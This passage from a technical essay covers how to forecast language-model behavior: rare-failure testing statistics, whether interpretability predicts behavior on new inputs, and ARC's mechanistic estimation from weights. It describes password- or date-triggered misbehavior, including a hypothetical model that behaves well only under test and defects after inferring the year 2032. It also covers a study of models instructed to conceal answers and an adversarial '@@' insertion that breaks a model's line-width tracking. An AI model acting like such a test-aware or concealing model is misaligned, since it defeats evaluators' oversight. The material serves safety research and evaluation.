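or about 0.2 percentage points. Yet any two runs disagree on about 1,000 images. Real images are not all either certain or coin flips, but Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, found that repeated training runs of standard image classifiers do make approximately independent errors. One run is therefore enough to estimate the accuracy of the next, while finding out which images are uncertain takes many.

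Averaging the outputs of similar networks helps little. Cheon's three weather networks were copies of one partly trained network, fine-tuned with different seeds and learning rates. Using one of them instead of all three made the forecasts only 0.8 percent worse.

Even 80 runs give only a rough estimate of the chance that a run learns a particular skill. If 56 of them learn it, the estimate is 70 percent with a standard error of about 5 points. A developer who can afford only one run of a large model has to estimate this chance from smaller models, and the chance may differ between model sizes.

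### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of requests. The chance that N independent tests contain no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. This falls to 5 percent when pN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After N tests without a failure, we can therefore be 95 percent confident only that

p < 3/N.

A system can pass ten thousand tests in a row and still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a service with ten million daily requests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Weather ensembles have the same problem. If none of an ensemble's 51 forecasts contains a flood, the probability of a flood could still be almost 6 percent, even if the ensemble is perfectly reliable.

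In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to get past this limit by getting more information from each test. A request that produces a harmless answer may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one on another run. They measured this probability, p, for every request in a test set and used the highest values to predict the highest p in a much larger set.

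In their model, if p is the highest probability of a harmful answer among n requests, −log p shrinks as a power of n. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Ten times as many requests reduced −log₁₀ p by a third, from 6 to 4. Each further tenfold increase reduces it by a third again, to 2.67 for 10,000 requests (a probability of about 0.2 percent) and 1.78 for 100,000 (about 1.7 percent). By this forecast, dangerous requests will turn up, even though the 1,000 test requests would probably produce no harmful answers.

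Jones and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude models for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability of success for any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, 75 percent of the forecasts were correct about whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

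The method fits its line to only the ten riskiest requests, so a few unusual ones can change the forecast a lot. It also assumes that the highest risks in a large set of requests follow the same pattern as those in a small set. If a model misbehaves only when a request contains a particular password, the probabilities for requests without the password may give no sign of the danger.

Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets from the same source, and did not study what happens when users start asking for different things. ECMWF faced a similar change in inputs in 2026, when it updated the physics-based system that supplies starting states to its learned ensemble. It found that the network's forecasts got worse with the new states, so it introduced a retrained version on the same day as the update. More forecasts from the old states could not have revealed this.

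Record-breaking weather also lies outside the training data, and results there are mixed. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* was followed by *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026).

### What the mechanism could add

Knowing a mechanism can help someone choose which runs to make. Random perturbations failed at ECMWF, but its forecasters could calculate which changes to the starting state would grow fastest, and those changes made a small ensemble useful. For language models, the corresponding knowledge would be which changes to a prompt can alter the answer. For example, someone who knows that a model measures nesting by averaging over the text would vary the length of the list before varying its contents.

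Training can sometimes replace this knowledge. Cheon found that in one of the weather networks, dropout added most of its variation in the tropics, but the differences between forecasts grew mainly in the storm tracks farther from the equator, as they do in the real atmosphere. The map of this growth had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of atmospheric instability. The network could learn this pattern without anyone building it in because weather records contain many thousands of outcomes, whereas developers have few or no examples of the rare failures they worry about.

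Cheon also tried to use the network's internals to predict when the spread would be unusually large or small three days ahead. For a measure of large-scale pressure patterns, the early spread and the atmosphere's instability together explained 1.6 percent of the variation. Adding 100 features from inside the network raised this to only 4.6 percent.

Knowing the mechanism can also show which runs share a cause. If the errors of N runs have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as

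N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty runs are worth fewer than five independent ones, and no number of runs is worth more than five. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds may share a flaw in this way, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right.

Knowing what triggers a failure would eliminate the most tests. Suppose an engineer has found a mechanism that can fail only when a request has a certain feature, and one request in 10,000 has it. To show that the overall failure rate is below one in a million, the engineer only has to show that fewer than 1 percent of requests with the feature fail. By the 3/N rule, that takes 300 tests without a failure, instead of three million on random requests. But if something else can also trigger the failure, the 300 tests will miss it, while three million random requests might include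 it.

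## Has knowledge of a network's internals predicted its behavior on untested inputs?

If engineers use a known mechanism to identify risky requests and test only those, they are assuming that the mechanism works the same way on untested inputs. Few interpretability experiments check this assumption. Most change the network and see whether its output changes as expected, which tests a different kind of prediction.

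### Changing the network or changing the input

Freezing parts of a model, as Gao and colleagues did with their quotation-mark circuit, tests what those parts cause. But when people use a model, its parts stay intact and only the input text changes. Someone who can accurately predict the effect of removing a part may still not know how the intact model will respond to an unusual request.

Even the effects of interventions are hard to predict. Researchers often describe a model's activations in terms of features, which are directions that respond to a recognizable kind of text. Steering means strengthening or weakening a feature to change the output. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" when a model reads a question about the color of grass. Weakening one changes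 the answer from green to red, while weakening the other has no effect.

The two features influence different later features. The one that had shown no effect mostly feeds features about the numerical codes that programmers use for colors, which suggested that it should matter for questions about those codes. When the team asked for the code for green, weakening that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

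Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given question. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one, and scored the right feature's position from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so guessing would average 0.5. When Claude saw only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, the usual way to describe a feature, the average was 0.457, barely better than guessing. It improved to 0.355 when Claude also saw which tokens each feature promotes and which later features it influences. The sample is small, and Anthropic describes such notes as preliminary.

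### Two rules that agree on familiar strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict responses to new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to judge whether strings of parentheses are valid. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Under the counting rule, the string is valid if

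o(n) = c(n).

Under the nesting rule, it must also satisfy

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n,

so that no parenthesis closes before one has opened. The string)( passes the counting rule, with two symbols of each kind, but fails the nesting rule at its third symbol.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could classify them all perfectly with either rule. The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, a setting that pushes weights toward zero during training. All of them labeled at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly. The team then tested them on 1,000 new strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses that were not properly nested. A model that counts parentheses should accept all of these strings, while one that checks nesting should reject them all.

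Sixty-six models accepted every string, and 28 rejected at least 90 percent. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, accepted a string only if it began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have used this rule on strings like those in training, because it would have mislabeled half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule came from a circuit that formed early in training, and that the models learned to override it only on familiar data.

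To predict which rule each model would follow, the team looked at its attention patterns on familiar strings. A position is a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing than opening parentheses. In "())()", the third and fifth symbols are violations. The models produce their output at a marker after the last symbol, so the team measured each head's attention from that marker to each position. A head tracks violations in a string if all of them get more attention than every other position, or all of them get less. A head is hierarchical if it does this in at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other positions.

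None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. But only 68 percent of the models that rejected more than half had such a head, so lacking one predicted a model's behavior less reliably than having one.

The way a model was trained also gives information about its rule, so Li and colleagues compared the hierarchical heads with a forecast based only on depth, number of heads and weight decay. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They fitted the forecasts on 150 models and tested them on the other 120. On those 120, the training settings predicted better than the hierarchical heads, scoring 0.95 against 0.85.

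However, when the test models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the fitting data, predictions based on the training settings scored 0.54, close to guessing, while predictions based on the heads scored 0.73. This case matters more to developers, who usually want forecasts for a model unlike the ones they have studied.

The second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions by moving either the main auxiliary verb or the first one. The team followed the training procedure from *Sometimes I am a tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2025), and the models differed almost only in their seeds. The team looked for heads in the first three of six layers that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary verb just before the model wrote the question. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76 percent mostly moved the correct verb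 in new sentences. The gain from knowing about the head was modest, because the published figures imply that about 53 of all 79 models, or 67 percent, did the same. Of the 20 models without such a head, about 8 did.

The gain may have been modest because the main auxiliary was always the first auxiliary in the familiar sentences. A head that helps a model apply the wrong rule, moving the first auxiliary, could therefore meet the same definition.

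### A sign of the rule that works against it

Hierarchical heads look like the mechanism behind the nesting rule, so removing their attention patterns should make a model worse at applying it. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations, while sign-matching heads do so only if the string's last symbol is a violation and otherwise attend more to the other positions.

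Removing attention patterns made models with violation-detecting heads reject fewer of the badly nested strings, as expected, but it made models with sign-matching heads reject more. Sign-matching heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though they made it follow the rule less well. Changing one head at a time had the same effects, but weaker. In the question-forming models, removing the attention patterns of the predictive heads changed performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so those heads predicted which rule a model followed without seeming to affect it.

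The result on parentheses is less strange given how the team found the heads that suppress the rule. They sorted heads by their behavior on the new strings, which a forecaster would not have. When they sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings instead, removing attention tended to weaken nesting for both types of head. Some heads change type between the two sets of strings, and a quarter of those that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on the new ones.

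The experiment also shows a weakness of ordinary causal tests. Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, so a researcher who tested only those strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly matter. The effects on new strings were often large, and across models their correlation with the effects on familiar strings was only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that can replace a missing part on familiar data but become unreliable on other data.

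They conclude that an explanation can be useful for prediction without being causally faithful, and compare their method to genetics, where researchers use inherited traits such as red hair to predict others, such as sensitivity to pain. People have reason to trust such a correlation only if it has held many times before. The team could calculate the 96 percent figure only because it had trained hundreds of models and checked what each one did. A developer who has only one large model might use earlier versions or smaller models instead, but the correlation could be different in them.

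Someone who found a nesting detector in a single model could reasonably have predicted that the model would follow the nesting rule. Testing a population of models showed how far to trust that guess, but also gave a reason to doubt that the interpretation was needed. A forecast from 15 general attention statistics, none of which involved nesting, scored 0.88 on randomly chosen test models and 0.75 on models with unfamiliar settings, slightly better than the hierarchical heads both times. However, fitting the forecast from general statistics required models whose rule was already known, whereas the idea behind the hierarchical heads came from thinking about the task.

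### When a causal role makes a better predictor

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that a causal role does help with a different kind of forecast, predicting which of a model's answers will be correct. They tested one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks and changed the inputs for each task in two ways, for example by adding typing errors or switching languages.

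One task is to find the name that is not repeated in a text such as "Anna and Ben were working at the office. Ben decided to give a book to" (here, Anna). Earlier research found that models solve this task by computing an intermediate variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues located the activations that hold this variable in Llama, then used them to check the model's answers to new prompts.

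In their best method, counterfactual simulation, the researchers copy the activations that hold the variable from the model's run on a new prompt into its runs on familiar prompts with other names. Suppose the model answered the new prompt with the first name. If it now picks the first name in the familiar prompts too, it probably computed the variable in the usual way, and the researchers predict that its answer to the new prompt is correct. If the copied activations have no consistent effect, the model probably reached its answer in some other way, and they predict an error.

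The main competing method used the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. On ordinary versions of the name task, confidence had an AUROC of up to 0.935 and counterfactual simulation had 0.999. When the researchers switched to Chinese names, the AUROC for confidence fell to at most 0.767, while the AUROC for simulation was still 0.997. Simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings.

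On another task, the two methods diverged as the inputs got harder. The model had to name a city's country after seeing two examples from a different country. With examples from Vietnam, it was right 89 percent of the time, and the best versions of both methods scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, its accuracy fell to 72 percent, and confidence scored at most 0.739, while simulation still scored 0.931.

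Simulation involves extra runs of the model, which might explain some of its advantage. A cleaner comparison uses the same kind of probe on different activations. Across the ten changed settings, probes averaged 0.78 on activations with a known causal role in the task and 0.68 on activations without one.

The method can only estimate whether an answer the model has already given is right. It needs that answer and then several more runs, so it can't predict what the model will do with a new input before the model is run on it. It also depends on how much researchers know about the mechanism. On ordinary questions from MMLU, which covers many unrelated subjects, simulation scored 0.785, lower than confidence at 0.810. Huang and colleagues attribute this to knowing only how the model handles the multiple-choice format.

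These results are compatible with those on parentheses, because the two studies compared different things. The parentheses study compared models. Hierarchical heads can correlate with the rule a model follows, even if the heads do nothing useful, if the same training conditions tend to produce both. Huang and colleagues compared inputs to one model. A correlation between that model's activations and its behavior can easily break when the inputs change, unless the activations are part of the calculation that produces the answer.

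Huang and colleagues found that the more reliably they could control a model's answers through a set of activations, the better those activations usually predicted errors. But some activations in early layers predicted errors poorly despite having strong causal effects. The team's explanation is that the model correctly computes the variables these activations encode whether or not its final answer is right, so they carry little information about where it goes wrong.

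### Building an input that fools the model

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used their knowledge of a mechanism to design a new input. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a maximum line width. The model has to start a new line when the next word would not fit, but it receives only a list of tokens, not an image of the page. The team found that attention heads in the early layers estimate how many characters have passed since the last line break. Other heads compare this estimate with the width of earlier lines, and the model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word.

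Some of these heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of text, the researchers found that the same heads could also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to computer code. In those files, it can make sense to start counting from "@@". This suggested that "@@" might also draw the heads' attention away from the previous line break in ordinary prose.

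The team inserted "@@" into a passage about chemical elements in which "aluminum" would not fit on the current line, keeping the line length the same. Before the insertion, the model gave a new line a probability of 0.79. Afterward, the heads attended to "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. The same insertion also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two texts was longer.

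They then tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most pairs had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of these were also symbols used in code or as separators. The pairs that disrupted the prediction most also tended to divert the heads' attention most, which supports the explanation.

This forecast came from one model rather than a population of models. The team predicted the kind of error but not its size, and did not predict which other pairs would work. Someone who knew nothing about the mechanism would also have found the weakness by trying all 180 pairs. For longer insertions there are too many possibilities to try, so knowing what the heads respond to would save more work.

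### Features that stop working on new data

An accurate description of a mechanism can fail outside the range where researchers fitted it. The study of Claude found that the model represents character counts along a curve resembling a helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measured how closely another model's activations followed an ideal helix. For counts from 20 to 150 characters, the helix accounted for 69 percent of the variation. When the researchers extended the range to 300, it accounted for only 18 percent.

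Features that predict errors can also depend on quirks of the test data. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a single feature in GPT-2 predicted failures on the repeated-name task with an AUROC of 0.839. But most of this success came from the wording of the prompts, and one ambiguous word played a large part. The score may not hold for prompts without that word.

Steering has the same problem. Li et al. cite Kissane et al. (2024), Kantamneni et al. (2025) and Smith et al. (2025) as evidence that a feature can influence a model's behavior on one kind of data but not on another. A successful intervention is therefore evidence about the inputs researchers tested, and forecasting behavior on other inputs requires a further reason to think the feature will play the same role there.

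### Tests on larger models

In 2026 several groups compared methods that read a model's activations with simpler methods that do not. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem would still solve most altered versions of it, such as ones with different numbers. The test problems are secret. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. In the organizers' early trials with an 8-billion-weight model, a probe of the model's activations was right 58 percent of the time, and a classifier based on how uncertain the model was while reasoning was right 69 percent of the time. Because the sample was small, these scores could vary by 8 to 10 points.

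*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested whether a probe could predict when a model's answers to physics problems depend on a shortcut. The probe had an AUROC of 0.760, while a language model that judged the problems from their text scored 0.480. A forecast fitted to entropy, a measure of how evenly the tested model spreads its probabilities over possible answers, scored 0.727. With 135 groups of problems, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the probe and the entropy forecast ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe may have had no advantage over entropy.

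Activations are more clearly useful when a model's outputs are misleading. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), researchers instructed a 9-billion-weight model to hide answers it could otherwise give. A detector using only output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.99 when the model gave false answers with low confidence, but 0.68 when it gave them with high confidence. A detector using activations stayed near 0.95. The study tested only one model, and the detector identifies concealment in answers already given, so it doesn't predict behavior on new inputs.

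The most direct test of forecasting used explanations of odd behavior in everyday conversations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising responses and tested which prompt edits would change them. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

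They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behavior. In some trials Claude could also use one of three tools to read the target model's activations: an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words; or a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features. None of the tools improved the forecasts for either of two target models. They also didn't help two other forecasting models, and they still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better instructions and settings for them.

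Karvonen and colleagues found a likely reason. The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but not how the two were connected, so the forecaster had to guess. For edits that changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as the cause of the other in only 0.6 percent of cases. The same tools had helped in earlier studies of models trained to have a hidden quirk, so success on behavior that was trained in deliberately may not extend to behavior that arises naturally.

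In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), by contrast, access to activations gave a large advantage. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions about a response that Qwen3.6-27B had not yet written, such as how it would begin or which example it would give. An activation oracle, which reads Qwen's activations, answered 71 percent correctly. An outside model that read only the prompt answered 48 percent correctly, and another outside model answered 43 percent correctly even after training on examples of Qwen's behavior. The oracle and the questions came from the same earlier project, so the oracle's training may have suited this test especially well.

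These two results probably differ because the forecasts were about different things. Qwen had already processed the prompt, so its activations could contain an early version of the response. Activations from one prompt are less likely to show what the model would do with another. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that most probes predict only properties of the current run, not behavior on future runs.

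None of these tools provides a worked-out mechanism like the bracket circuit or the character counter. The failure in Karvonen's test is therefore evidence that reading activations is not a general aid to forecasting, but a detailed explanation of the random-number mistake might still have helped. The oracle made correct predictions about Qwen without explaining the calculation behind them, so its success does not show that anyone understood how Qwen chooses its first words.

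### What would make a test fair

To tell more easily whether knowledge of a network's internals improves a forecast, researchers should record the prediction before they see the result, test it on inputs that differ from those used to find the explanation, and compare it with the best forecast based on behavior alone.

Recording predictions beforehand matters because a researcher who examines many heads and features will find some that match the results by chance. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, recorded six predictions for each model, all with numerical pass marks, before calculating any results on the reserved data. It reported both failures and successes. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of training, did the same and also set aside three random seeds whose results nobody would look at until a later replication.

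The new inputs must be able to show that the explanation is wrong. If they resemble the old ones, a correlation unrelated to the mechanism will predict the network's behavior on them equally well. The badly nested strings were a good choice because the two rules gave opposite answers on all of them. A forecaster should also have to make predictions before running the model on the new inputs. Karvonen and colleagues enforced this by letting the forecaster read activations but not change them or the prompt, since either change could have revealed the answer.

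A forecast based on a network's internals should be compared with one based on behavior alone, and both should have the same examples of past behavior and the same opportunity to learn from them. The behavior-only forecast may be hard to beat. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used some of a model's answers to infer its beliefs and predict its other decisions, including in subject areas new to the forecaster. More capable models behaved more consistently across settings, so predicting them required less information about each one. If this trend continues, behavior-only forecasts will become more accurate as models become more capable, and explanations of their internals will have to add more to be worth the effort.

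A text-only baseline is especially important for activation oracles. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, warn that an oracle may reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then answer as any reader of the prompt would. It could then appear to report the model's internal states while using only the text. *Predictive Credit* (2026) measures how much an AI agent's explanation of a planned experiment improves forecasts of the result. As a further control, the researchers also give the forecaster an explanation from a different case. If the mismatched explanation helps as much as the right one, the benefit did not come from the explanation's content.

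The test must also be large enough to detect a realistic gain. Suppose that two forecasters disagree on 20 percent of yes-or-no questions, and the one who knows the mechanism is right in 60 percent of those disagreements. That forecaster's accuracy is higher by

0.20 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.04,

or four percentage points. With m disagreements, the standard error of the 60 percent figure is about 0.5/√m. For the figure to be 1.96 standard errors above one half, m has to be at least (1.96 × 0.5/0.1)², or about 96, which means about 480 questions in total. A test with 135 questions would usually miss a gain of that size.

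## Can behavior be calculated from the weights without running the network?

Suppose that a network fails disastrously only when three conditions hold at once, and that each of them holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of failure is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single failure. Someone who knows about the three conditions can instead measure how often each one holds, using roughly a million runs per condition, and multiply the three frequencies.

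The example comes from *Competing with sampling* (2025), by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on mechanistic estimation. This means deducing an average or a probability of a network's outputs from its weights, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble sampled ones. ARC's researchers hope to calculate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even if the system has never done so in a test.

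The shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If one hidden cause, such as a password in the input, made all three hold at once, failures could be as common as one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. Measuring each condition separately would not reveal this, so the evidence for independence has to come from the network's structure.

### The matching sampling principle

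Some networks may have little structure to exploit, so ARC does not expect its methods to beat sampling on every network. It conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least about as well as sampling with the same amount of computing, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

To state it, let M be a network with weights θ. Its input has two random parts: c, which sets the question, and x, over which we want the average output. An estimator G receives the weights, the question and an explanation π of the network's structure. The principle says that every type of network has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation, such that for every tolerance ε:

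time for G ≤ constant × (time for one run of M) / ε²

average over c of (G − E[M])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var[M]

length of π ≤ constant × length of θ

and G is mechanistic. E[M] and Var[M] are the mean and variance of the output over x. The first two lines describe what someone could achieve by averaging 1/ε² random runs. The third keeps the explanation from growing much longer than the list of weights, though it may still be far too long for a person to read.

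ARC's first version had no c, so the explanation could contain the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it without using any structure. Adding c, a random question, closes this loophole because there are too many possible answers to write down. If c has 100 bits, for example, there are about 10³⁰ of them.

ARC defends the principle by arguing that any difference too large to be chance must have a cause, which an explanation can identify. For example, suppose a circuit turns 100 random bits into a 0 or a 1. By a simple calculation, it should output 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49 percent of the time. It takes about 10,000 random runs to notice the difference.

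One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs. For example, "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" is true for 1/8 of all inputs, but treating the two halves as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If the explanation includes the shared x₂, the estimator can correct the error. Another possible cause is that only the first ten bits matter and, by chance, 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations produce a 1. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations to get the exact answer with about a tenth of the runs.

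### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they are correlated on others. It can examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it does not treat them as representative.

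*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how such an estimate changes as more facts are learned. The task is to add up the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The first digit is 5, which changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Someone who treated that digit as a representative sample would guess 20 × 5 = 100. Once all twenty digits are known, the mechanistic estimate equals the correct total of 78.

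The same rule can lead to odd estimates for networks. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of zero, and the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero for large n. ARC accepts this because it believes that if the network really does output 1 on every input, a short explanation of that fact exists, and an estimator given that explanation can get the right answer.

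The rule is so strict because a capable model might behave well only when it is being tested. *Low probability estimation*, Hilton's talk on ARC's work, describes a hypothetical model that checks every document it reads for clues to the current year and behaves differently once it infers that the year is 2032. To trigger this in a test, someone would have to forge documents convincing enough to fool the model.

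A good mechanistic estimator would make the testers' job easier. They could randomize details they don't know how to fake, such as the president's name, so that a tiny fraction of the documents would be convincing. The estimator might then identify three neurons that each respond to one detail and together trigger the change, and calculate a nonzero probability of the change without anyone finding a document that causes it.

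### Carrying a distribution through the layers

ARC's most developed method is cumulant propagation. It summarizes the distribution of inputs in a few numbers and calculates how each layer changes them. The simplest useful version tracks the mean of every neuron and the covariance of every pair of neurons, which measures how much the two rise and fall together.

We can work through it for a tiny network with two inputs, X₁ and X₂. They are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer of weights computes

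Z₁ = X₁ and Z₂ = 0.6X₁ + 0.8X₂.

A weight matrix W turns a list of means μ into exactly Wμ and a covariance matrix Σ into exactly WΣWᵀ. Here both means stay at 0, both variances are 1 (for Z₂, 0.6² + 0.8²), and the covariance is 0.6 because the two neurons share X₁.

The next step is a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. For a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU's output has a mean of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and a mean square of 1/2, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. For the covariance, the method multiplies the old value, 0.6, by the average slope of the ReLU at each of the two neurons. The slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so it averages 1/2, and the new covariance is about 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.15.

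The second layer subtracts one result from the other and applies another ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. If we treat the difference as Gaussian, we can estimate the network's average output without running it: the average after the ReLU is 0.399 × √0.382, or about 0.247.

The exact average is 0.178, so the estimate is 38 percent too high. Part of the error comes from the covariance, whose exact value is 0.180. A larger part comes from treating the difference as Gaussian, even though it is exactly zero whenever Z₁ and Z₂ are both negative, which happens 35 percent of the time.

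Both problems shrink in a wide network with random weights. Each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related numbers, so the sum is close to Gaussian. Typical covariances between different neurons also shrink, to about 1/√n when each layer has n neurons. With 256 neurons per layer, that is about 0.06, and the largest term the covariance shortcut leaves out is about fifty times smaller than the one it keeps.

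The method can reduce the remaining error by tracking higher cumulants. Cumulants are a series of numbers that summarize a distribution, starting with its means and covariances. Those of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how a distribution departs from one. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

### When the calculation beats sampling

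ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, worked out how to make it competitive with sampling. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are networks that alternate weight matrices with simple nonlinear functions. The wide MLPs in the paper are like the tiny network above but have many more neurons.

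One run of such a network takes about n² multiplications per layer, because each of the layer's n neurons has n incoming weights. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε, so its total computation is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the computation for their best method is proportional to n/ε². With 1,000 neurons per layer, their method would need a thousandth of the computation that sampling does if the constant factors were the same.

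The theorem applies under several conditions:

- The weights are independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are Gaussian too.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The nonlinear functions are polynomials, which the ReLU is not. Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to other functions with more work.
- The target ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

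The guarantee also concerns the average error over random choices of weights, so it allows large errors for some unusual networks.

The team tested the methods on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, comparing each estimate with the average of about 17 billion sampled runs. With four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best methods beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold.

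This accuracy required a correction at the ReLU step. For a neuron's own variance in the tiny network, the covariance shortcut gives 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 instead of 0.341, and this kind of error does not shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the method no longer kept up with sampling in wide networks.

The comparison counts arithmetic operations, excluding redundant ones that better software would avoid. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized it for the hardware.

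Depth is a more basic limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulants tracked. With K = 3, doubling the depth would make the squared error up to eight times as large. The error from sampling does not grow with depth, and at width 256 with eight hidden layers, sampling did better than the fourth-order versions.

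### Estimating rare events

The advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that output 1 if a neuron's input was above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of crossing the threshold. Their method used about as much computing as 5,695 sampled runs, and its typical error was under 30 percent even for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

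With the same budget, a sampler would almost always miss an event that rare and estimate its probability as zero. If it did catch one, its estimate would be at least a hundred times too high. The mechanistic method outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit.

One alternative was a hybrid that estimated the first three cumulants by sampling at the last step and calculated the probability of a crossing from them. It came second, ahead of a version that assumed a Gaussian. Much of the gain therefore came from describing the shape of the distribution instead of counting crossings, and calculating the cumulants from the weights improved the result further.

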